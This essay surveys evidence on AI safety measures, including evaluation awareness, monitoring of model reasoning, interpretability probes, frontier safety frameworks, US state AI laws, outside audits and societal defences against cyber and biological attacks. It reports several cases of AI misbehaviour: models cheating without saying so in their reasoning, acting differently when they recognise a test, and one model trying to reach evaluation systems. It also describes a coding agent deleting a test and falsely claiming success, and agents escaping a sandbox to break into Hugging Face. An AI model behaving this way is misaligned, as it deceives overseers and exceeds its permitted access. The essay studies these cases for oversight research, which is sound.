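Other results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it secretly broke rules, and other research in which this had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. Evaluators who know that a model recognises tests therefore still don't know how to correct its score. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside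 evaluator has at least once declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Declining is honest, but it leaves the developer with less evidence for deciding whether to release the model.

More realistic tests should help. In the replayed ChatGPT conversations, models showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as rarely as they did in real use. Developers can also turn real failures into tests, but only after the failures have happened. After incidents with an agent that worked on very long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the agent and built new tests from those incidents. It found that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in use.

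### Monitoring as a backup

If tests before release are unreliable, developers can watch the system afterwards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

A day earlier, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had warned that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Developers commonly have one AI agent check another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. This works best if the written reasoning reveals what the agent is about to do. In AISI's tests of cheating, models often broke the rules without mentioning it in their reasoning. In some other runs, a model considered whether a step would count as cheating and then took it anyway, which a monitor could have caught.

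The warning applies to tests as well as monitoring. Testers read the same reasoning to find out whether a model recognised the test or cheated on it, so if the reasoning becomes less informative, they lose one of their main ways of checking a suspiciously good score.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to get around this problem by studying a model's internal activity instead of its words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Every probe scored above 0.7, which means that, given one random prompt of each kind, it would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So all six models represent the difference somehow, but a probe that scores 0.7 would be far too unreliable to certify a single answer. The scores also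 don't show whether the models use this information.

Anthropic tries to find out whether a model's recognition that it is being tested changes its behavior. For its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how far the model's internal recognition of a test had shaped what it did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that recognition had influenced a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about the direction or size of the effect. The criticism is fair, because the 43% could include many cases in which the model became safer and many in which it became more reckless, and these would require opposite corrections to its score.

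A better check is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. That is close to what a tester needs, but these researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what they were looking for. When others adjusted test awareness in ordinary models, the effects varied in size and direction between models.

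One reason may be that evaluation awareness is better understood as several partly related processes than as one, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests. If so, a tool that suppresses one process could leave the others working, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the model no longer recognised the test. For now, interpretability can give testers good reasons to distrust a score, but it can't guarantee that a safeguard works.

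### What a proof can cover

A formal proof could in principle guarantee that a safeguard works, because it covers every case its assumptions allow. The computer check of the calendar agent's email rules came close to this, but it relied on someone having labelled the appointment as private.

A proof about the language model itself would first need an exact definition of the behavior to be ruled out. Engineers can define exactly what it means for a program to open a network connection, but nobody has an equally exact definition of text that helps someone make a virus.

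Proof is therefore more promising for the software around a model, such as a sandbox or the rule that an agent can't send an email without approval. In one of its cheating tests, AISI accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve, and a model responded by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI said the attempt could have succeeded if it had not built those systems securely. A proof that the barrier holds would be valuable there even if nobody understood why the model tried to get past it. It would not help with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the chatbot does harm without crossing any barrier.

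### Testing people and society too

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue that tests of the technology are essential but can't establish that a system is safe. They were all at Google DeepMind, so this is partly a developer's criticism of its own industry. They propose evaluating systems at three levels: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society.

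Suppose a company adds a warning label to health answers that may be wrong. A test of the technology would count how many wrong answers get the label. A test with users would check whether people who see the label believe the answer less, or stop noticing the label after a week. A study of society would look for wider effects, such as whether fewer people see a doctor or trust in accurate health information falls. The label could do very well in the first test and fail the second because people ignore it.

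Weidinger and colleagues say that the boundaries between levels are gradual, and they don't expect evaluators to finish one level before starting the next. For example, an attack on a model tests the technology, but the effort the attack takes depends partly on people. AISI's count of expert hours measures some of that effort.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of the agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of it evading checks. In one session, an agent that had to convert some tests deleted one it couldn't get to work. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but told the user that it had converted the tests.

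The false report went to somebody who might have relied on it, which a benchmark can easily miss. The study also needed no access to a big developer's private records, because its sessions came from a public data set and from the coding agents used at Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. But the users may not be typical, since programmers who share their sessions, or who study AI agents for a living, may well give different instructions from everyone else.

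The 2% figures also describe only the agents' behaviour, not its effects. A false report that the programmer spots at once wastes a few minutes, while one that nobody spots may put a fault into a product. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to find out what happened afterwards, for instance by asking the programmers what they had believed or by tracking the faults. So the study goes beyond an ordinary capability test but is not a full test at the second level.

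The data-labelling experiment on automation bias measured how people reacted to an AI's mistakes, which no test of the AI alone could have done. But it required thousands of participants, and labelling data is very different from treating patients. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time researchers have repeated such a study in a few hospitals.

Evidence about effects on society takes even longer to arrive. Bengio and colleagues found signs of falling demand for early-career writers, but these appeared only after AI products were in wide use. The signs also reflect many products and everything else that affected the labour market, so nobody could use them to decide whether a company should release a particular model.

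The useful level of testing therefore depends on the safeguard. A filter that blocks virus recipes acts mostly before anyone reads an answer, so attacking the filter is a good way to test it. A warning label works only if people respond to it, and requiring a doctor to approve an AI's reading of a scan works only if the doctor checks the reading. Testing only the software provides little evidence about whether those two safeguards work.

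## Do rules and commitments for developers reduce risk?

A test result reduces risk only if the developer acts on it, which can be expensive. Suppose a monitoring system would cost a developer $10 million a year and prevent $50 million of harm a year, but only $2 million of that harm would fall on the developer, through lost customers and bad publicity. The developer would be $8 million a year better off without the system. If courts made it pay for all the harm, the system would save it a net $40 million a year.

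Competition can also push two rivals to release early even if both would rather spend another month on testing. A rule that requires the extra month removes this pressure, as long as it covers all the rivals that matter.

Liability changes a company's incentives by making it pay after something has gone wrong. Reporting duties and audits can work earlier, because they give regulators and the public information the company might prefer to keep private. Voluntary commitments rely mostly on companies wanting to avoid the embarrassment of breaking them.

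### If-then promises

A Frontier AI Safety Framework is largely a set of "if-then" commitments. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, promises to test for it, and explains what it will do if a model has that ability. This design is attractive because a company can agree to expensive precautions before it knows whether it will need them, and before a launch date is at stake.

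The best evidence that frameworks affect developers' behaviour is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google added safeguards as a precaution in 2025. They might have added similar safeguards without a written framework, but the frameworks at least committed them to a response in advance.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that developers use, but finds that they typically lack explicit quantitative limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's threshold of significantly helping people to make or use weapons describes what a model can do. A limit on risk might be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model contributes to an attack that kills many people. Without such a limit, nobody can tell whether a company that keeps its promise to add safeguards has added enough.

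The frameworks also cover only some kinds of risk. A threshold about weapons of mass destruction does not cover a chatbot that discusses gun violence with a future school shooter. Outside checking is mostly optional, because each company decides when it is appropriate or feasible. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

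### Promises kept and promises changed

AI companies have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. Starting in 2023, companies made public commitments to the White House, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how well they had kept them. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

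A low score doesn't prove that a company did little, because little information was public and some companies may have done more than they disclosed. Much of the commitments' wording was also too vague to show what would count as keeping them. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so two years later outsiders could not be sure what many of the companies had done.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, one commitment at a time. About three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that substantially speeds up research and development used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an illustration. The new version refers only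 to "historical rates", although the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

The three-quarters figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as changes, just under half of all changes were weakenings, so developers were adding commitments as well as weakening them. Some of the weakenings may have been sensible, since a company can learn that a test it promised to run is useless.

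The companies told readers little about these changes, which is harder to defend. Developers gave some explanation for eight of the revisions. Those explanations did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, including 30% that they did not mention even in general terms. They omitted or were unclear about 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the improvements. The exact percentages are uncertain because Claude models did much of the sorting and only Zhu checked it by hand, but two other Claude models got broadly similar results on a sample.

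### What the laws require

Governments have begun to turn some of these promises into duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the European Commission could fine them from August 2026. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter must keep a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, if they can find any.

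Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the Act. When *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) came out in January, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. They must still obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe, but they must show compliance another way.

Three American states have passed laws of their own. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it protects some whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. In all three states, the heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the main differences:

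| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits start in January 2028 |
| People killed or seriously hurt before a risk counts as "catastrophic" | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

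Property damage of more than $1 billion also counts as catastrophic in California and Illinois. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people besides the attacker, would not qualify in any of the three states. Illinois requires developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident threatens someone's life, but a user's conversations about guns would not be such an incident.

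The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also addresses marginal risk. It doesn't count the risk from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a library, but a developer can't use this exclusion because another AI model, such as a rival's chatbot, provides the information. This prevents each release from becoming part of the baseline for the next.

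Of the three state laws, only California's is in force as of early December 2026. New York is still building the office that will run its scheme, and that office can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time appointment in September. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that by mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers and the state's attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law.

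The penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that just meets the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, and one with annual revenue of $50 billion does so in about ten minutes. Developers may well worry more about bad publicity from a state lawsuit than about the fine.

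### A break-in below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. California had a law in force for reporting critical AI incidents, but the state said the break-in didn't meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

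Illinois's definition might not have covered it either. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or the harm from an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether an incident meets those conditions could be disputed at length. Illinois also has a second source of information, since large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of AI, normally every three months.

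The gap in California's law is serious because the law's main purpose is to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, makes them disclose the results, and uses what it learns to write better rules later. If the state doesn't receive a report when AI agents break into another company, it is missing some of the evidence it most needs. The public heard about this case, but OpenAI could have met its duty under SB 53 without telling the state. The Carnegie report lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to fix.

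Other evidence of the law's effect is scarce. Zhu compared framework revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect and found no fall in the share of unclear or missing explanations, which was 60% in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect. Nobody has shown that any of these laws has reduced harm. This is not surprising after less than a year, and it will remain difficult to show because the disasters the laws aim to prevent are rare. Even five years without an AI catastrophe in California would be weak evidence that SB 53 works.

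### What experts expect to work

In the absence of results, we can look at what specialists expect. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) compiled 27 measures from earlier research and a workshop for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They asked 76 experts in fields such as AI safety, infrastructure and discrimination whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of large-scale risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. The table shows the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues singled out as priorities, with the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

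| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside checks on how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar structures | 59–79% |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
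| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

Most of these are institutional measures, though the list also includes filters. Their exact order means little because the sample wasn't random, and even in a random sample of 76 people, a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Only about six of the experts worked in industry, so the survey includes few views from people who would have to carry out the measures.

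The experts in the survey rated ideal versions of the measures. Uuk and colleagues assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well, and competent regulators would oversee it. Incident reporting ranked first under those assumptions, but the experts were not rating a law whose reporting threshold is too high to cover the Hugging Face break-in.

### Who lets the evaluators in

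OpenAI did let outsiders investigate that break-in. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at the company in July and August. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR published a detailed report in late August.

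On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI didn't give a more specific reason.

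The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also warn that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals may have discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

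Outsiders can't settle this without the messages and the policies, which OpenAI holds. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have broken a rule about sensitive information, and the rule may have been too strict for someone whose job was to help an outside investigation. Whatever happened, the investigators depended heavily on OpenAI, which invited them, decided what they could see, and employed the people who answered their questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a related pressure on evaluators, who may soften their conclusions because they need the developer to give them access to its next model.

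Voluntary access can still be useful. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is more direct evidence of a benefit than any yet available for the state laws. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised to make the arrangement permanent. But a company can withdraw such a promise when an evaluator becomes inconvenient.

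Charnock and colleagues propose that companies and evaluators agree on access in advance, with reasons for any refusal, and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details from a report but not unfavourable findings. Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already have on-site inspections, and the law gives inspectors access even if the company disliked their last report.

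From 2028, Illinois's audits will reduce the dependence on developers' goodwill. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again the next year has a reason to be lenient. The developer may also restrict note-taking and send the state a redacted copy of the report.

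Legal protection for staff who blow the whistle could help too, but existing laws are narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to California's SB 53 reduced the number of people it covers. Illinois's law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That might include a researcher who investigates rogue agents, but probably not an engineer on another team who notices a problem.

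### Capture, delay and paperwork

Critics of AI regulation often warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Big developers might support heavy rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, or they might get lawmakers to weaken the rules for everyone.

The first worry is weaker than it might seem from OpenAI's call in August 2026 for California to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), because the revenue threshold spares small companies the most expensive duties. In New York, for example, all developers of frontier models must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but only large ones need a safety framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Most start-ups don't train frontier models at all.

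There is better evidence for the second. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology companies lobbied against SB 53 and that the final version lost safety and liability provisions. California's governor had already vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho that the veto was a mistake. Companies can also gain influence because there are few specialists. Since working on the Carnegie report about how to implement SB 53, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California Office of Emergency Services. These moves are not improper, but they mean that regulators and companies often draw on the same people.

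Companies have even more control over voluntary frameworks than over rules, so capture is a good argument for better rules but a poor one for relying on those frameworks. Capture also makes the loss of the liability provisions more significant, because a court can act on harm below every threshold in the state laws, and British Columbia, for example, doesn't have to show that more than 50 people died.

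However, the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. A company with $20 billion in assets can pay at most $20 billion, even if a disaster costs $200 billion. Lawsuits can also discourage companies from looking for signs of danger among their users. OpenAI's staff flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations, which is now part of the lawsuits against the company, and another company might conclude that it is safer to monitor its users less closely. It would not have that option if the law required monitoring.

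Another objection is that legislatures move too slowly to regulate AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) accepts that AI changes faster than detailed rules can, and argues that this makes mandatory transparency the right place to start. A law that requires companies to publish their own safety plans doesn't go out of date whenever someone invents a new test. New York's office can also add rules without waiting for the legislature.

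But the timetables are still slow. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the first audits are due in 2028, and the state has until January 2029 to publish its first report on incidents. Developers will probably have released several generations of new models by then. The size threshold may also become outdated, because Illinois counts the computing power a developer uses for later rounds of training but not the computing power the finished model uses to answer questions. Gaps like this have already made some older rules less useful.

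The complaint that companies will comply only on paper is the most convincing of the three. A developer covered by these laws has to follow its own framework, so it can stay within the law by promising less. California and Illinois require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the justification can explain why the framework changed without listing everything that changed. An auditor who reads only the latest version would treat the weaker promise as the standard.

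Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. They could do most of this by publishing a marked-up copy. Anthropic already does so for most of its revisions, but it didn't for the largest one. In a smaller revision that Zhu traced in full, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries left two unclear or unmentioned.

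This would require few resources and make it harder for a company to loosen its rules unnoticed, but the company could still loosen them openly. To prevent that, lawmakers or an independent body would have to set some of the thresholds. Between 51% and 78% of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought this would work. Illinois lets developers set the thresholds themselves.

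## Do protections in wider society reduce harm?

Rules for developers mostly help before anyone misuses a model. Once an attack is under way, the damage depends largely on how well the target can cope. Narayanan and Kapoor would place the main defences with potential targets, but those defences need evidence that they work as much as filters do.

### One attack on a hospital

Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network and lock its files until the hospital pays a ransom. The agent checks every device the hospital has connected to the internet and finds a former employee's old account, whose password has leaked.

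The hospital can resist by requiring a second proof of identity, so that the password alone is useless, or by checking for forgotten accounts before the agent does. If the agent gets in anyway, the hospital can absorb the attack by cutting off the infected part of the network while the rest keeps running. It can recover without paying if it has kept copies of its data offline, where the agent can't reach them. It can adapt by finding out how the agent got in, fixing the weakness and telling other hospitals.

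A cyberattack on the University of New Mexico hospital in October 2026 shows what some of these protections look like in practice. It isn't clear whether the attackers used AI, but the hospital would have had to respond in much the same way if they had. A phone alert told staff to unplug all desktop computers and take their mobile devices off the Wi-Fi (Greig, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*, 2026). The health system sent ambulances elsewhere for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery and appointments for the rest of the day. Two days later, it said that all its facilities were fully functional and that it had paid no ransom (Greig, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*, 2026).

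The lesson for next time is less clear because accounts of the attack conflict. EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026) reports that the attackers claim to have reached 36,000 systems and patients' data, while officials say the attack hit only the devices staff use, not the core servers. The barriers inside the network may have worked if the officials are right, but the hospital has much more to fix if the attackers are.

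Sending ambulances away also works only if another hospital can take the patients. The New Mexico system has the state's only burn unit and its only top-level trauma centre. Bengio and colleagues give a similar example from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when New York's airports reopened fairly quickly but flights were still delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. AI could make it harder to send patients elsewhere, since a gang running many agents at once might attack several neighbouring hospitals on the same day.

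Ransomware attacks on healthcare cause serious harm even without AI. Journal of AHIMA's *AI agents are changing ransomware attacks on healthcare organizations* cites a study in which 44.4% of these attacks disrupted care. It also cites a 2026 study that found deaths rose by 34–38% among patients who were already in hospital when an attack began. If 3 in 100 such patients would normally die, that is about one more death per 100 patients. These figures show how much harm a good defence could prevent, but they don't measure the effect of any particular defence.

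### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening is one of the few resilience measures that researchers have tested against AI directly. A customer sends a supplier the genetic sequence they want made and some information about who is ordering. The supplier's software compares the sequence with lists of known pathogens and toxins. Staff review close matches and may ask the customer to explain or vouch for the order. *CRC-Screen* (2026) attributes this practice to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and comparable suppliers.

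The software has two well-known weaknesses. Very short pieces of DNA contain too little information for a reliable match. A protein can also sometimes keep its function after many of its parts are changed. AI tools for designing proteins are good at finding such changes, and the software may then miss the altered version because it looks for matches to known sequences.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews the work of Wittmann and colleagues, who used AI tools to design variants of dangerous proteins and found that existing screening did not reliably detect them. They reported the problem privately so it could be fixed, and the revised software detected far more of the variants. They evaluated four screening systems and found that some of the updated tools could detect proteins of concern, but warned that better design tools would soon require better screening.

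This is encouraging, because the defenders found the gap first and largely closed it. It also shows that moving a defence out of the model does not necessarily make it less technical, since DNA screening has much in common with a chatbot's input filter. Both compare a request with examples of dangerous ones, struggle to recognise a dangerous request that has been skilfully rewritten, and need regular repairs.

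The tests measure detection, but harm also depends on other factors. A variant that the software misses may not work as a toxin, and a person who receives the DNA still has most of the laboratory work to do. On the other hand, perfect screening of every order by suppliers with 80% of the market would not stop 80% of attackers, because an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from one of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds that screening practice varies substantially and points out that benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, can bypass suppliers' checks.

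Nobody can count the biological attacks that screening has prevented. The case for screening rests largely on its low cost compared with the harm of even one attack. That case would be much stronger if screening covered every supplier and machine.

### Patching against a $168 attack

Evidence from real AI-assisted attacks is easier to find in cyber security. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out break-ins, often with cheap open models. The agents worked fast and without tiring, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC said ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

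This supports the case for patching, which means installing updates that repair known flaws. But the evidence is the judgement of experienced investigators, who did not compare organisations that followed the advice with those that didn't. The NCSC also sees mainly the attacks that somebody noticed. It says current tools are easy to detect, but future ones may not be.

A much less comforting result came a week later, from a simulated company network called Zero Energy that AISI had built to test whether AI models could break into a well-defended target. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier test on a small, weakly defended network, though AISI reported that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), Zero Energy took five months to build, followed many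 of the recommended practices, and had no deliberately planted way in.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so it would very probably succeed more than three quarters of the time under the same conditions. However, AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026), so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A real company might have noticed the intruder within those 15 hours and disconnected it. Although the test provides a lot of evidence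 about resisting an attack, it therefore provides almost none about absorbing one.

The two findings are compatible because the NCSC described what criminals did in the autumn, mostly with weaker models, while AISI measured what the best models could do without restrictions. But open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap persists, criminals may be able to download models comparable to the best ones AISI tested by the middle of 2027, and the NCSC's reassurance about good practice could then stop holding.

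### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a field. It shifts towards attackers when attacks become easier or more damaging, and towards defenders when attacks become harder or less damaging. A new tool that helps both sides can still shift the balance if one side can use it sooner.

Suppose a software company publishes a fix for a flaw. Attackers need 20 days to work out the flaw by studying the fix, and a hospital needs 30 days to install the fix, so the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to 2 days, the hospital is exposed for 28 days, even if the company also used AI and wrote the fix in an afternoon.

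Installing a software update is the slow step at a hospital, for reasons that have little to do with writing code. Staff have to check that the update won't disable a scanner, find a time when doctors can do without the system, and get permission to turn it off. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a server by mistake, but a patient could die if a hospital lets an agent shut down machines that look suspicious.

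After the AISI test, the NCSC advised organisations to connect less of their equipment to the internet and to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). In the example above, a hospital that did so would be safe even from attackers who needed only two days. But an organisation that currently takes a month to install fixes would find this advice hard to follow.

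In the longer run, defenders have a big advantage because they can look for flaws in their own systems first and remove them for good. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to search a test copy of its own research platform and found several real problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the makers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a single month. As of early November, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which suggests that the lull was short.

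Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. This is plausible, since a vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than a software patch. So even if AI eventually makes software much safer, that would be a poor reason to expect it to protect people from biological weapons too.

### Marks on AI-generated media

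A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer's software adds to a model's output. One method for text uses a secret key to split the possible next words in half at every step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words. An ordinary text of 200 words would have about 100 of them, give or take 7. If the model picks a favoured word 70% of the time, a text of the same length would have about 140, which would almost never happen by chance.

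Someone can weaken a watermark by having another model reword the text. If the rewording replaces three quarters of the words without regard to the key, the new text will have only about 110 favoured words. Roughly one ordinary text in twelve has at least that many, so the count is no longer strong evidence that the text was watermarked. Image watermarks are small changes to the pixels, and cropping, compressing or redrawing the picture can damage them in a similar way.

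Provenance metadata is a record of where a picture came from, which the camera or AI tool attaches to the file and signs with a digital code. If someone edits the record, the code no longer matches. This makes the record hard to fake, but anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot.

Both methods therefore work better for labelling the content of people who don't mind the label. A newspaper can use provenance data to show that a photograph is its own, but a fraudster will remove the mark or use an open-weight model with watermarking switched off. Viewers can't tell from a missing mark whether a picture is real, and an attacker could add an AI watermark to a genuine photograph to discredit it.

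Watermarks also help only if platforms check for them and viewers notice the resulting labels. Suppose 80% of fake pictures still have their watermarks when people upload them, half of platforms check for watermarks, and 30% of viewers notice the label. If these are independent, viewers notice a label in 12% of cases, and some of them will believe the picture anyway. Making the watermark impossible to remove would raise the figure only to 15%, while getting every platform to check would raise it to 24%. Bengio and colleagues list labels and detection software among the measures for resilience, but describe algorithms for detecting AI-generated content as still at an early stage.

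### Teaching people to spot fakes

Media literacy programmes try to make people better at judging what they see, with or without a label. The best evidence predates the current generation of AI. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) showed randomly chosen people a short list of tips for spotting false news. In the United States, the share of people who rated false headlines as accurate fell from 32% to 24%. In a rural part of northern India, where far fewer people used social media, the tips had no measurable effect.

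An eight-point drop is a good result for a few minutes' reading. But the tips also made people slightly more doubtful of true headlines, a side effect that could matter more as fakes become common. If 5 of every 100 pictures someone sees are fake, a lesson that makes her reject 2 more fakes and 4 more genuine pictures leaves her worse informed. Some of the usual advice, such as looking for odd formatting, is also less useful against a polished AI fake. Teaching people to check who published something may be more useful, because that check doesn't depend on how convincing the fake looks.

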